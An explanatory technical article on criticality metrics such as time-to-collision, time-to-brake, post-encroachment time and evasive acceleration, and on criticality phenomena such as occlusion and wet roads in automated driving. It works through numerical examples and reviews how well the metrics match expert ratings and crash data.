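# Criticality metrics and criticality phenomena in automated driving

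## Two ways to describe danger in traffic

Engineers who build and test automated vehicles describe danger in traffic in two ways. A criticality metric is a function that assigns a number to a traffic situation, such as the seconds left until two road users collide. A criticality phenomenon is a circumstance that tends to accompany danger, such as a blocked view or a slippery road. The metrics come from half a century of road-safety research, and most of them indicate danger only when road users are already close to colliding. The phenomena are a newer idea, from German research on automated driving in cities. Many of them are present before road users are on a collision course, so they might allow earlier warnings. The question is whether engineers can derive the phenomena systematically or can only collect them from individual accidents.

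Suppose an automated car is driving at 50 km/h along a wet city street towards a pedestrian crossing. A parked van hides part of the crossing, and a pedestrian is standing behind the van. The usual metrics do not indicate any danger at this moment. They rely on a motion model, which is an assumption about how road users will move next. The simplest model keeps everyone's speed and heading constant, so it predicts that the pedestrian will stay still and the car will drive past without a collision. Time-to-collision (TTC), the time until contact if both road users move as the model predicts, is therefore infinite. Required deceleration, the weakest constant braking that would prevent the predicted collision, is zero. Time-to-brake (TTB), the time left before full braking can no longer prevent the predicted collision, has no finite value. Only an observer who can see both road users could work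 out even these values. The car's own sensors have not detected the pedestrian, so its software cannot include the pedestrian in the calculation.

Three phenomena are nevertheless present: the occlusion (the van blocks the line of sight), the crossing, and the reduced friction of the wet road. The car could in principle detect each of them before it sees the pedestrian. When the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, TTC drops from infinity to about 1.4 seconds. Required deceleration jumps from zero to almost 5 metres per second squared, and the car has to achieve that on a wet surface with no reaction delay.

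### The terms

*Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving* (2015), by Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues, supplied the vocabulary for such examples. A scene is a snapshot of the environment, including the scenery, movable objects, road users and the relations among them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. According to *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026), this definition of a scenario has been widely adopted and included in ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise even when every component works as designed. Under the original wording, reprinted in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021), a scene can be complete only in simulation. In the real world, it is incomplete and uncertain, and always reflects some observer's point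 of view. At the crossing, a drone above the street would record a pedestrian who is missing from the car's scene.

Criticality is the combined risk to the road users involved if the present traffic situation continues. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) adds three points to this definition. First, an assessment must consider the probability and type of harm, as well as what the road users can physically do and are likely to do. Second, it looks ahead only until they have carried out their intentions, which here means until the car has passed and the pedestrian has reached the far kerb. Third, criticality rises as fewer ways to avoid harm remain. On this reading, the crossing scene is critical before the pedestrian moves, because it is risky for the car to continue at 50 km/h and the wet road has already removed some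 of the ways to avoid harm.

A systematic review, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), found that most studies of critical scenarios do not explicitly define criticality and define only the measure they use in its place. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) gives 1.5 seconds as a common threshold for TTC. A study that equates criticality with a TTC below that threshold would class the crossing scene as uncritical until the pedestrian steps out, and it would have no separate definition of criticality against which to check that result.

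A criticality metric is a tool for measuring criticality, distinct from criticality itself. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a function κ: 𝒮 × ℝ⁺ → O. The function takes a traffic scene from the set 𝒮 and a point in time, and returns a value on a predefined scale O, which may include plus and minus infinity. Some metrics instead evaluate whole scenarios retrospectively over a period of time. The value expresses some aspect of criticality, and most metrics cover only a few of the relevant circumstances, such as distance, time or vehicle dynamics.

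A criticality phenomenon is a concrete influencing factor in a scenario, or a combination of factors, that is associated with increased criticality. Neurohr and colleagues also call phenomena classes of danger. The class "occlusion", for example, includes the van at the crossing, a hedge at a junction and a bus at a stop. The definition includes combinations because single factors are often harmless. *Criticality Analysis as part of the VVMethods Safety Argumentation* (Neurohr, 2021) treats edge cases, the rare situations that worry developers most, as combinations of phenomena. Because the definition requires only an association, it takes a causal analysis to determine whether a phenomenon causes danger or merely occurs alongside something else that does.

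Researchers look for phenomena within an operational domain, which is the traffic environment they analyse for a whole class of automated vehicles, such as German urban roads. An operational design domain is narrower and covers only the conditions for which a manufacturer designs one particular system. Analysing a domain for a whole class is useful because a finding about occluded crossings, for example, applies to every vehicle of that class in that domain, whoever built it.

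Most of the vehicles in question are at Level 4 on SAE International's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself within a limited set of conditions and, if something goes wrong, has to reach a safe state without relying on a person to take over. In an ordinary car, an emergency braking system can work well with TTC alone, because the driver has (or should have) already slowed down for the van and the rain, and the system has to cover only the last second or two. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) likens the safety principles that engineers might derive from phenomena to driving-school advice about taking care in rain and frost. In a Level 4 vehicle, the software has to supply that caution as well. Westhofen and colleagues argue in their review of metrics that developers need to identify the relevant factors early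 in development, since the human driver is no longer there as a fallback.

### From brake lights to automated vehicles

Road-safety researchers began to study conflicts because accidents make poor data. Laureshyn and Várhelyi (2018), in *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique*, list the reasons: accidents at any one site are rare and largely random, many go unreported, and records usually contain little about what happened just before the impact. Relying on accidents also means waiting for people to get hurt. Near-accidents are far more frequent, and a roadside observer can watch them happen.

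Perkins and Harris (1968) made the first systematic attempt to describe danger in traffic in *Traffic conflict characteristics*, a General Motors study of intersections. They distinguished more than twenty types of conflict and recognised them by evasive action, such as braking or swerving. Grayson, Hydén and colleagues (1984) pointed out in *The Malmö Study* that this criterion is flawed because brake lights come on in routine slowing as well as in emergency stops.

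Research in the 1970s largely sought a better indicator of danger than brake lights. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed a scale based on the time remaining until two vehicles collide (TTC). In Canada, trials of the General Motors method in several cities in 1972 and 1973 led researchers to post-encroachment time (PET), the interval between one road user leaving a patch of road and the other arriving there. Allen, Shin and Cooper (1978), in *Analysis of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, reviewed videotapes of collisions and conflicts, judged brake application inadequate, and tested seven other definitions, at least two of which explained accidents better. Christer Hydén in Lund measured TTC at the start of the first evasive action and called the result Time-to-Accident. Together with the speed at that moment, it became the basis of the Swedish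 technique.

In 1977, researchers from several countries met in Oslo and agreed on a general definition of a traffic conflict, which survives in slightly different versions. In the Swedish manual, two or more road users approach each other so closely that there is "a risk of collision" if their movements remain unchanged; in the Malmö report, a collision is "imminent". The Swedish technique is stricter than the manual's wording and requires a collision course. The stricter sense is more useful here, so a traffic conflict will mean an encounter in which the road users would collide if their movements stayed unchanged. At the crossing, the conflict begins when the pedestrian steps out.

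Conflict studies became less common after the early 1990s, mainly because human observers were expensive, but automated video analysis later revived them. Developers of automated vehicles then adopted traffic researchers' surrogate safety measures and called them criticality metrics. They use these metrics to search recorded traffic for critical scenarios, judge test results, monitor risk while driving, and give a vehicle's planning software quantities to minimise. Westhofen and colleagues warn in their review that the older measures were designed to analyse human behaviour, and that a measure that works well when one car follows another may work badly at an urban intersection.

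Criticality phenomena were introduced alongside the metrics in 2021, when *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2021) proposed a procedure for reducing the unlimited variety of traffic situations to a finite, manageable set of phenomena and their causes. This procedure, called criticality analysis, comes before the design of any particular vehicle. The work was part of VVM, a project on methods for verifying and validating automated vehicles in cities. The German Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action funded the project, and Bosch and BMW coordinated it. VVM concentrated on Level 4 and 5 vehicles and held its final event in November 2023.

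A year later, some of the same researchers asked whether phenomena could show risk sooner than metrics do. In *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*, Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) use the example of a kindergarten. At pick-up time there are children beside the road, and children behave unpredictably. Statistically, that can precede a rise in required deceleration or a fall in time-to-brake. A vehicle that recognises the kindergarten and the time of day has reason to be cautious before either metric changes.

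### Measurement or factor, early or late

In the kindergarten paper, the metrics measure "late" factors, which closely precede a conflict, and the phenomena come earlier in the chain. This holds as a rule of thumb, but it merges two distinctions. The first is between a measurement and a factor. A metric returns a value, usually with the help of a motion model, while a phenomenon is a feature of the traffic that is either present or absent. The second is whether the information is available before a conflict or only once one is under way, and both metrics and phenomena can be of either kind.

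| | Before a conflict | During a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | time headway | TTC, time-to-brake, required deceleration |
| Phenomenon | occlusion, pedestrian crossing, wet road | strong braking manoeuvre |

Time headway is the time a following vehicle needs to reach the current position of the vehicle ahead. Two cars driving 14 metres apart on a motorway, both at a constant 100 km/h, will never collide, so their TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. But their headway is half a second, which is alarmingly short. Time headway is formally a metric, and it shows the danger before the front car brakes.

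Strong braking usually means that somebody has already noticed the danger, but it still fits the definition of a criticality phenomenon. For a third vehicle driving behind, it may even be an early sign of danger. In *Identification and Analysis of Criticality Phenomena within the GIDAS database*, Schoenawa and Neurohr describe a fatal accident from the largest German in-depth accident database in which 16 phenomena were present. These included rain, reduced friction, a pedestrian crossing and strong braking by one of the road users.

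Whether a metric is late also depends on what it is compared with. Salah and colleagues sort metrics by when their values become known. They class TTC as anticipatory because software can compute it while the encounter is still unfolding. They contrast it with observed PET, which can be calculated only after both road users have passed through the same spot, one after the other. TTC is therefore available earlier than PET but later than the sight of a parked van. Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022) argue in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts* that it also matters when in the encounter TTC is read. An analyst can identify the lowest TTC only after the road users have avoided a collision. TTC at the start of the evasive action, which Hydén used, describes the encounter while a collision is still possible.

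Occlusion is an early sign that something could go wrong, but the van may stand by the crossing all day and nearly every car will pass it without incident. A vehicle still needs measurements to determine whether a person is about to step out and how hard it would have to brake.

Researchers also need criticality metrics to decide which factors to carry forward to causal analysis. Neurohr and colleagues first want evidence that a factor accompanies higher criticality, and they call for validated metrics with a suitable threshold to provide it. If the chosen metric stays at infinity through most encounters at intersections, a factor that is dangerous there can look harmless, and analysts may drop it.

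## How conflict metrics are calculated and why they react late

A metric's motion model has more influence than its formula on whether the metric stays at infinity throughout an encounter. In their review, Westhofen and colleagues collected 43 metrics and rewrote them in a common notation that separates the model from the formula. In this notation, p₁(t + s) is the model's predicted position for road user 1 after another s seconds, and d is the distance between two such positions. Engineers can replace a constant-velocity model with a more elaborate one without changing the formula, and the metric may then become finite several seconds earlier.

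### A car and a stationary obstacle

For two road users A₁ and A₂ at time t, time-to-collision is

TTC(A₁, A₂, t) = min({s ≥ 0 : d(p₁(t + s), p₂(t + s)) = 0} ∪ {∞}).

To calculate time to collision (TTC), an analyst projects both road users forward along their predicted paths and takes the time until they first touch. If they never touch, the TTC is infinite. When one car follows another and both hold their speed, the TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed, d / (v₁ − v₂).

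If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, the required deceleration is (v₁ − v₂)² / (2d). Braking at a constant deceleration b to remove the speed difference Δv = v₁ − v₂ closes the gap by Δv² / (2b) metres, which can't exceed the available gap d. Traffic researchers also call the required deceleration the deceleration rate to avoid a crash.

The brake threat number (BTN) is the required deceleration divided by the deceleration available to the vehicle. When the BTN is 1 or higher, braking can no longer prevent the predicted collision.

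For a stationary obstacle, the formula for time-to-brake follows from the stopping distance. A car that waits s seconds before braking covers v·s metres and then needs another v² / (2a) metres to stop, where a is the available deceleration. Setting the sum equal to d gives

TTB = d/v − v/(2a) = TTC − v/(2a).

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a broken-down lorry. It can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road, but at only 2.9 m/s² on a slippery one with a friction coefficient of about 0.3.

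| | 40 m, dry | 20 m, dry | 40 m, slippery | 20 m, slippery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 2.9 s | 1.4 s | 2.9 s | 1.4 s |
| Required deceleration | 2.4 m/s² | 4.8 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² | 4.8 m/s² |
| BTN | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| TTB | 2.0 s | 0.6 s | 0.5 s | −∞ |

TTC and required deceleration are the same on both roads because their formulas, unlike those for BTN and TTB, don't include the braking that the brakes and tyres can deliver. At 40 metres, the slippery surface cuts the time left for braking from 2.0 to 0.5 seconds. At 20 metres on that surface, it is too late to stop, which is written as a TTB of minus infinity, and a car that brakes fully still hits the lorry at about 32 km/h.

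Reduced friction is a criticality phenomenon that some metrics include as a parameter. *Time To Stop*, which *Assessing the Criticality of Longitudinal Driving Scenarios using Time Series Data* (2023) describes as a correction of TTC, accounts for road and weather through the friction coefficient. The crash potential index is the probability, averaged over time, that the required deceleration exceeds the available deceleration. The available deceleration is assumed to follow a normal distribution that depends on the road surface and the brakes.

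This helps only if the vehicle has a usable estimate of friction before it reaches the obstacle. Even then, friction affects TTB only once the model predicts a collision. If nothing is in the way, TTB is infinite on an icy road, just as it is on a dry one.

### Crossing paths

When road users cross each other's path, analysts often want to know how narrowly they missed. Post-encroachment time (PET) measures this on the patch of road that both of them use:

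PET = t_entry(A₂) − t_exit(A₁).

If a pedestrian steps out of a car's lane and the car passes through the same spot 1.2 seconds later, PET is 1.2 seconds. Calculating it requires only a recording of what happened, not a motion model. But a dangerous encounter can have a long PET and so appear safe, for example when a driver brakes hard, stops short of the pedestrian and then takes a while to pull away. If both road users are in the same spot at once, PET is undefined.

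Predictive encroachment time (PrET) replaces the recorded times with predicted ones:

PrET(A₁, A₂, t) = min({|s₁ − s₂| : p₁(t + s₁) = p₂(t + s₂), s₁, s₂ ≥ 0} ∪ {∞}).

To calculate PrET, the analyst looks for a point where the two predicted paths cross and subtracts one arrival time from the other. The road users do not have to arrive at the same time, which makes PrET much more useful than TTC at a junction. If two cars approach at right angles, both at 50 km/h, with one 2.0 seconds from the crossing point and the other 2.8 seconds, PrET is 0.8 seconds. TTC is infinite, even if the model includes the cars' real dimensions, because two cars 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide collide at this speed only if they arrive within about 0.45 seconds of each other.

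PrET can overstate criticality when road users are still far from the junction. Neurohr and colleagues point out that it is zero for two road users who are both 20 seconds away, although one of them will almost certainly have slowed down or turned off by then. Their scaled version multiplies the difference between the arrival times s₁ and s₂ by their sum, which gives |s₁² − s₂²|. This raises the value for distant encounters, but the result is still zero when the arrival times are equal. Fehnker's later variant, the duration-dependent PrET, fixes this. In most cases it multiplies the difference by the shorter arrival time and counts each factor as at least one second.

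| Predicted arrival times | PrET | Scaled PrET | Duration-dependent PrET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s and 20 s | 0 s | 0 s² | 20 s² |
| 20 s and 21 s | 1 s | 41 s² | 20 s² |
| 2 s and 2.5 s | 0.5 s | 2.25 s² | 2 s² |

Another remedy is to combine metrics. The conditional required acceleration equals the required acceleration if the scaled PrET is below 3 s², and zero otherwise. Two cars travelling at 50 km/h, both due to reach the junction in 20 seconds, would fall below that threshold, but either could stop before the crossing point by braking at 0.35 m/s², which is too gentle to be called critical.

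### Where the delay comes from

TTC, TTB and required deceleration react late mostly because they indicate danger only if the model predicts contact, and a model that follows a single future for each road user seldom does so early. This is a minor problem in car following, where both cars occupy the same lane and a faster follower eventually closes the gap, but a serious one at intersections. Allen and colleagues argued in 1978 that paths often cross there but that road users rarely reach the same place at the same time. Models that represent each road user as a point make the problem worse, because two points almost never meet exactly.

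Westhofen and colleagues describe how TTB can jump to infinity from one moment to the next. For example, the model may predict a collision with an oncoming car, which then turns by about a degree so that the predicted paths no longer meet. TTB becomes infinite, a value that indicates a harmless scene, although the danger has hardly changed.

The review also selects metrics for an unprotected left turn, in which one car turns across the path of an oncoming one. Early on, it rules out TTC, TTB and the other metrics that use a predicted collision as their indicator. It keeps PET, PrET, BTN, required acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and several estimates of collision probability. Keeping required acceleration and BTN is a little surprising, since by the review's definition required braking is zero whenever the model predicts no contact. The selection is based on expert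 judgement, and Westhofen and colleagues call for more empirical work on most of the properties it relies on.

Better geometry solves part of the problem. A model can represent road users as areas instead of points, or calculate several trajectories and check them for collisions. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023) defines a collision as any spatial overlap between a vehicle and another object, and allows for vehicle movement in up to three dimensions. Its comparison of conventional one-dimensional measures with three-dimensional ones supports using the latter. Maps can also introduce errors. Neurohr and colleagues cite a study of urban traffic by Schneider and others, in which metrics based on fixed lanes produced both false alarms and misses because road users in cities often do not keep to the mapped lanes.

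A constant-velocity model doesn't account for what people intend to do, so it predicts that a driver who is about to turn will go straight across the junction. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at signalised intersections, states that turning, yielding, braking and changes in pedestrians' paths often violate TTC's assumptions there. It also cites a 2024 finding that TTC performs worse when predicting more than about two seconds ahead. The model can miss conflicts, and it can also predict collisions that will not happen, for example when a driver coasting towards the back of a queue intends to stop.

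Conflict metrics also depend on what the sensors detect. For the pedestrian hidden behind the van, a different motion model helps only if it includes people who might be present but undetected.

### The cost of looking further ahead

Engineers can make a metric react earlier by assuming that road users will do something dangerous. Potential time-to-collision, for example, assumes that the car in front is braking at a constant rate. If that rate is 8 m/s², the two cars from the earlier example, driving 14 metres apart on a motorway at 100 km/h, would collide after 1.9 seconds, so the metric has a finite value while both drivers are still cruising. *Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026), the online catalogue that accompanies the review, lists this metric as having high sensitivity in car following but low specificity, since drivers ahead do not usually slam on the brakes.

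Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model of safe driving from 2017, builds a worst case into a minimum distance. For one car behind another, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection*, give it as

d_min = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + ρa)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂),

or zero if the result is negative. The rear driver takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at a in the meantime, then brakes at no less than b₁, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b₂. For the two cars at 100 km/h, a response time of half a second, no acceleration, and braking at 6 and 8 m/s² give a minimum distance of 30 metres. They are driving at less than half of that. The result needs no separate threshold, but it depends heavily on the assumed values. If both cars brake at 8 m/s², the minimum falls to 13.9 metres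 and the same pair is just within the limit.

Worst-case time-to-collision is the shortest time in which two road users could collide, given every trajectory the motion model allows for both. Westhofen rates its sensitivity as almost maximal and its specificity as low. For example, on a city street, the car 40 metres from the lorry needs 2.9 seconds to reach it. A pedestrian walking briskly at 2.8 m/s covers about 8 metres in that time, so anyone within 8 metres of the car's path, which includes everybody on a busy pavement, might be in front of it when it arrives.

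False alarms may be acceptable when the metric is used, as intended, to decide which parts of a test drive to record, because a needless recording only takes up some storage space. If the metric controlled the brakes, false alarms would make the car useless, because it would brake for everybody on the pavement.

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger et al., 2026) compares metrics with its own criticality labels for pedestrians in a large set of simulated accident scenarios. TTC had a precision of 0.99, meaning that nearly every pedestrian it flagged was labelled critical, but its recall (sensitivity) was 0.03. SACRED, a set of conservative minimum distances designed for motorways, had a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.09.

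Both results need some caution. The labels appear to depend on whether a pedestrian walking in any direction could reach the car's path within the time considered. That is itself a worst-case prediction, which a constant-velocity metric was unlikely to match. SACRED's precision is also almost identical to that of two other metrics, whose recalls are 0.29 and 0.97. One would expect this if about 9% of the pedestrians were labelled critical and all three metrics flagged pedestrians more or less at random. The experiment shows how much TTC misses by this standard, but it is weak evidence that motorway distances detect danger to pedestrians.

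Probabilistic metrics weigh possible futures by their likelihood, rather than considering only one future or treating all of them equally. Some simulate many random trajectories and count the collisions. Others divide the road into cells and calculate how likely each road user is to occupy each cell at a given time. Both approaches give a sudden leap into the road less weight than an ordinary step along the pavement. Their results depend on how accurate the probabilities are, which is one reason researchers have turned to models that learn them from the surroundings.

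### Thresholds

Using a metric to identify critical situations requires choosing a threshold. For TTC, Neurohr and colleagues give typical thresholds of 1 to 3 seconds, and Gamerdinger and colleagues found values from 1 to 4 seconds in their 2025 literature review. Recent work has not settled on a figure. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026), a collection of 300,000 driving scenarios generated by language models, classifies a scenario as unsafe if TTC drops below 0.5 seconds and as a near miss if it drops below 1.0 second. It also sets a minimum TTC of 4.0 seconds for easy scenarios, 2.5 for medium ones and 1.5 for hard ones.

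The next table shows the distance from the lorry, in metres, at which the car from the example would reach each threshold when approaching at 50 km/h on a dry road. The thresholds come from Westhofen's catalogue, except for the highest and lowest TTC values.

| Metric and threshold | Typical use | Distance to the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| TTC 4 s | upper end of the literature | 56 m |
| TTC 3 s | separating critical from uncritical data | 42 m |
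| Required deceleration 3.4 m/s² | classifying scenarios | 28 m |
| TTB 1 s | threshold for critical | 26 m |
| TTC 1.5 s | separating critical from uncritical data | 21 m |
| TTB 0.4 s | checking whether braking is still an option | 18 m |
| Required deceleration 6 m/s² | automatic emergency braking | 16 m |
| TTC 1 s | separating critical from uncritical data | 14 m |
| BTN 1 | point of no return | 12 m |
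| TTC 0.5 s | "unsafe" in *AgentDrive* | 7 m |

At this speed, a threshold of 0.5 seconds identifies only encounters in which braking can no longer prevent the collision. Such a threshold may be reasonable for labelling simulation outcomes, but it would be useless as a warning.

Whether a fixed TTC threshold warns early enough also depends on the road surface and the car's speed. The car can no longer stop once TTC falls below v/(2a), which is 0.9 seconds on the dry road and 2.4 seconds on the slippery one. A warning at 1.5 seconds comes almost a second too late on the slippery road. This minimum rises with speed, and a car driving at 130 km/h on a dry motorway needs a TTC of at least 2.3 seconds to stop before a stationary obstacle. TTB already accounts for speed and available deceleration, so a threshold of 1 second flags the lorry at 26 metres on the dry road and at 47 metres on the slippery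 one.

Thresholds for the other metrics vary as well. Westhofen lists 1 and 1.5 seconds as critical values for PET and treats anything above 2 seconds as normal interaction. Some thresholds for time headway are legally enforced. Germany recommends 1.8 seconds and fines drivers below 0.9. Austria recommends 2 seconds but starts fining only at 0.4, and Sweden recommends 3 seconds and fines below 1.

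Researchers who compare whole scenarios need to condense a series of values into one figure, and often take the lowest TTC. Time exposed TTC instead adds up the seconds during which TTC is below a threshold τ, and time integrated TTC also counts how far below it is:

TET = ∫ 1[TTC(t) ≤ τ] dt

TIT = ∫ 1[TTC(t) ≤ τ] · (τ − TTC(t)) dt.

The bracket equals one while the condition holds and zero otherwise. TET and TIT fluctuate less than a single minimum, but both still depend on the threshold and the motion model. If TTC stays infinite throughout a near miss at a junction, both are zero.

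### When a late reaction is the right one

A metric that becomes finite only near a conflict is close to ideal for an emergency braking system. The system should intervene only when a collision is imminent, because unnecessary hard braking endangers the people behind. Westhofen and colleagues rate TTC's specificity as high because a model with a single future predicts a collision in few harmless situations. This feature, which makes TTC miss so many conflicts at intersections, also makes its low values trustworthy in a queue of traffic. They therefore call TTC a reliable indicator for emergency braking on motorways. Regulators also use late criteria. The catalogue lists a required deceleration of 5 m/s² from UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, in connection with emergency manoeuvres. The car in the example would reach that value 19 metres from the lorry.

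An automated vehicle may be able to wait even longer than the TTB, because it can also steer. Moving 1.8 metres to the side at a lateral acceleration of 6 m/s² takes about 0.8 seconds at any speed, in an idealised calculation that ignores the time needed to turn the wheels. Stopping from 100 km/h at 8 m/s² requires a TTC of 1.7 seconds. Between those two values, braking can no longer prevent the collision but swerving still can, provided that the next lane is free. Time-to-react covers this case by taking the latest moment at which at least one manoeuvre from a given set, usually braking, steering or accelerating, would prevent the collision. Human drivers rarely swerve in an emergency, so TTB is usually more realistic for them.

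The argument for late metrics holds only if the vehicle is already driving slowly enough for late action to suffice. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead, on a road surface that allows a deceleration of 2.9 m/s². A car travelling at 30 km/h can brake to a stop in 12 metres. At 50 km/h it needs 33 metres, so it cannot stop in time, whatever threshold its software applies to TTC, TTB or required deceleration. The car therefore has to slow to 30 km/h before the pedestrian appears, in response to the van and the road surface.

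## Tests of conflict metrics against human ratings and real crashes

Researchers can calculate how early a metric can react, but they need data to test whether it picks out the right encounters. Neurohr and colleagues call a metric valid if its values come close to representing the actual probability and severity of an accident. Nobody can observe that probability for a single encounter, so researchers check whether the metric sorts situations into critical and uncritical ones in the same way as an independent reference, called the ground truth. This reference can be human ratings or records of real crashes.

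### Choosing a threshold from human ratings

In the simplest procedure, an expert watches a set of scenarios and labels each one critical or uncritical. The analyst picks a threshold for the metric, such as a required deceleration of 4.5 m/s², and counts how often the resulting classifications match the expert's labels. Sensitivity is TP / (TP + FN), where TP is the number of critical scenarios the metric flags and FN is the number it misses. Specificity is TN / (TN + FP), where TN is the number of uncritical scenarios it does not flag and FP is the number of false alarms.

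The analyst then varies the threshold. At one extreme the metric flags nothing, so sensitivity is 0 and specificity is 1, and at the other extreme it flags everything and the values swap. Plotting sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every threshold in between gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A common way to pick one point on the curve is to maximise Youden's J:

J(τ) = sensitivity(τ) + specificity(τ) − 1.

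J is 0 for a metric that flags scenarios at random and 1 for a metric that always agrees with the expert.

*Application of Evolutionary Algorithms to Analyze Criticality in Urban Traffic Scenarios* (Fehnker, 2022) applied this procedure to three scenarios in the driving simulator Carla, with Fehnker as the only rater. According to a summary by Neurohr and colleagues, the best TTC threshold in one scenario gave a specificity of about 0.94 and a sensitivity of 0.71, so J was 0.65. Fehnker, who had decided what counted as critical, also designed and tested a new metric, the Predictive Conflict Index, and selected it as the most valid one for a scenario in which parked vehicles hide a cyclist.

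The validation worked in one scenario and failed in the other two, which Fehnker then left out of the search for critical cases. It is unclear whether the TTC figures come from the scenario in which it worked, because the summary labels the TTC curve "Scenario 2" and a plot from the later search "Scenario 1".

The threshold behind those figures was 0.24, presumably in seconds, far below the usual 1 to 3 seconds. At a TTC of 0.24 seconds, a car on a dry road can stop before a stationary obstacle only if it is travelling at less than about 14 km/h. So a threshold can agree well with someone's ratings of whole scenarios and still be useless as a warning. The sensitivity and specificity are also probably slightly too high, because the same ratings were used to both choose and test the threshold.

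Youden's J gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity, which suits few applications. Westhofen and colleagues point out that a vehicle's planning software, for example, may need guarantees on specificity. J also does not account for how rare critical situations are. If one scenario in a thousand were critical, a metric with the values above would raise about 84 false alarms for every critical scenario it detected.

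### A larger test with expert labels

In *Inverse Universal Traffic Quality*, Schütt, Zipfl and colleagues (2023) used 29,569 scenes of recorded urban traffic, 4,263 of which human experts had labelled critical. A scene counted as critical if it contained a collision or near-collision, or if a small change in speed or path could have led to one, for example because moving cars passed within half a metre of each other. The researchers used established thresholds rather than fitting new ones. The J values in the table are calculated from their sensitivities and specificities.

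| Metric | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 1.5 s | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Distance between vehicles | 1.0 m | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| PET | 1.5 s | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Worst-case TTC | 0.47 s | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Traffic quality, variant 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Traffic quality, variant 1 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

TTC has almost the same specificity here as in Fehnker's scenario but only a fifth of the sensitivity. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap. Fehnker fitted the threshold to the ratings and rated whole scenarios, in which TTC has to drop only once to count as a hit, whereas in the larger test it has to be low in each critical scene. The experts also labelled close passes as critical, and TTC is infinite during a close pass if the model predicts no contact. TTC classified 82% of the scenes correctly,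 but a metric that never flagged anything would have reached 86%.

"Traffic quality" is the researchers' own metric. It combines how much speeds vary across the scene, what share of the vehicles is within the car's braking distance, how much speeds vary among those vehicles, and the car's own recent speed and acceleration. The score is reduced if the nearest vehicle is far away. The metric may have scored best partly because closeness is used in both its formula and the labelling rule. Agreement with the experts was still modest. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.302 for variant 2 and lower for every other metric. Schütt and colleagues traced most of the false alarms to vehicles that passed close to each other at high speed in separate lanes.

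Changing the threshold cannot fix errors that come from the motion model, such as the false alarms and misses that Schneider and others found in metrics based on fixed lanes. For example, when a driver leaves the mapped lane to pass a parked van, a model that keeps the car in its original lane may predict a collision with the van that will not happen and miss one with an oncoming cyclist. A threshold that flags more situations would reduce misses only by adding false alarms, and one that flags fewer would do the reverse.

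### Evasive acceleration

Crashes offer a reference that does not depend on anyone's impression. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, replayed 658 reconstructed crashes to compare TTC and other metrics with a new one, evasive acceleration (EA). They define it as

EA(t) = min ‖a‖ such that r(t + s) + ½as² ∉ C for all s between 0 and T.

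Here r is the predicted position of one road user relative to the other, C is the set of relative positions in which their outlines overlap, and T is the prediction horizon. The vector a is a constant extra acceleration in any direction on the road plane. EA is the smallest magnitude of a that would keep the two road users apart. Because a acts on their relative motion, it does not matter which of them brakes or swerves.

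The car approaching a broken-down lorry at 50 km/h usually needs less acceleration to steer around it than to stop before reaching it. If the car has to move over by 1.8 metres, it needs a lateral acceleration of about 2 × 1.8 / TTC².

| | 40 m from the lorry | 20 m from the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 2.9 s | 1.4 s |
| Required deceleration | 2.4 m/s² | 4.8 m/s² |
| EA | 0.4 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² |

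When the distance halves, TTC halves and required deceleration doubles, but EA roughly quadruples. EA stays low while a slight swerve would still avoid a collision, then climbs steeply.

EA still needs a motion model. Cheng and colleagues assume that each road user either holds a constant velocity or keeps turning at its present rate, calculate EA for all four combinations, and take the average. This handles turning cars better than ordinary TTC does. But if none of the four combinations leads to contact, EA is zero.

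Wang, Popp and Winner (2022) had already measured danger by the effort needed to escape it in *Acceleration-Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment in Automated Driving*. Their metric is the smallest acceleration needed to avoid a collision with a single manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and it can allow for the delay before the brakes or steering respond. They reported higher precision and recall than TTC on motorway data. EA also considers manoeuvres that combine braking and swerving.

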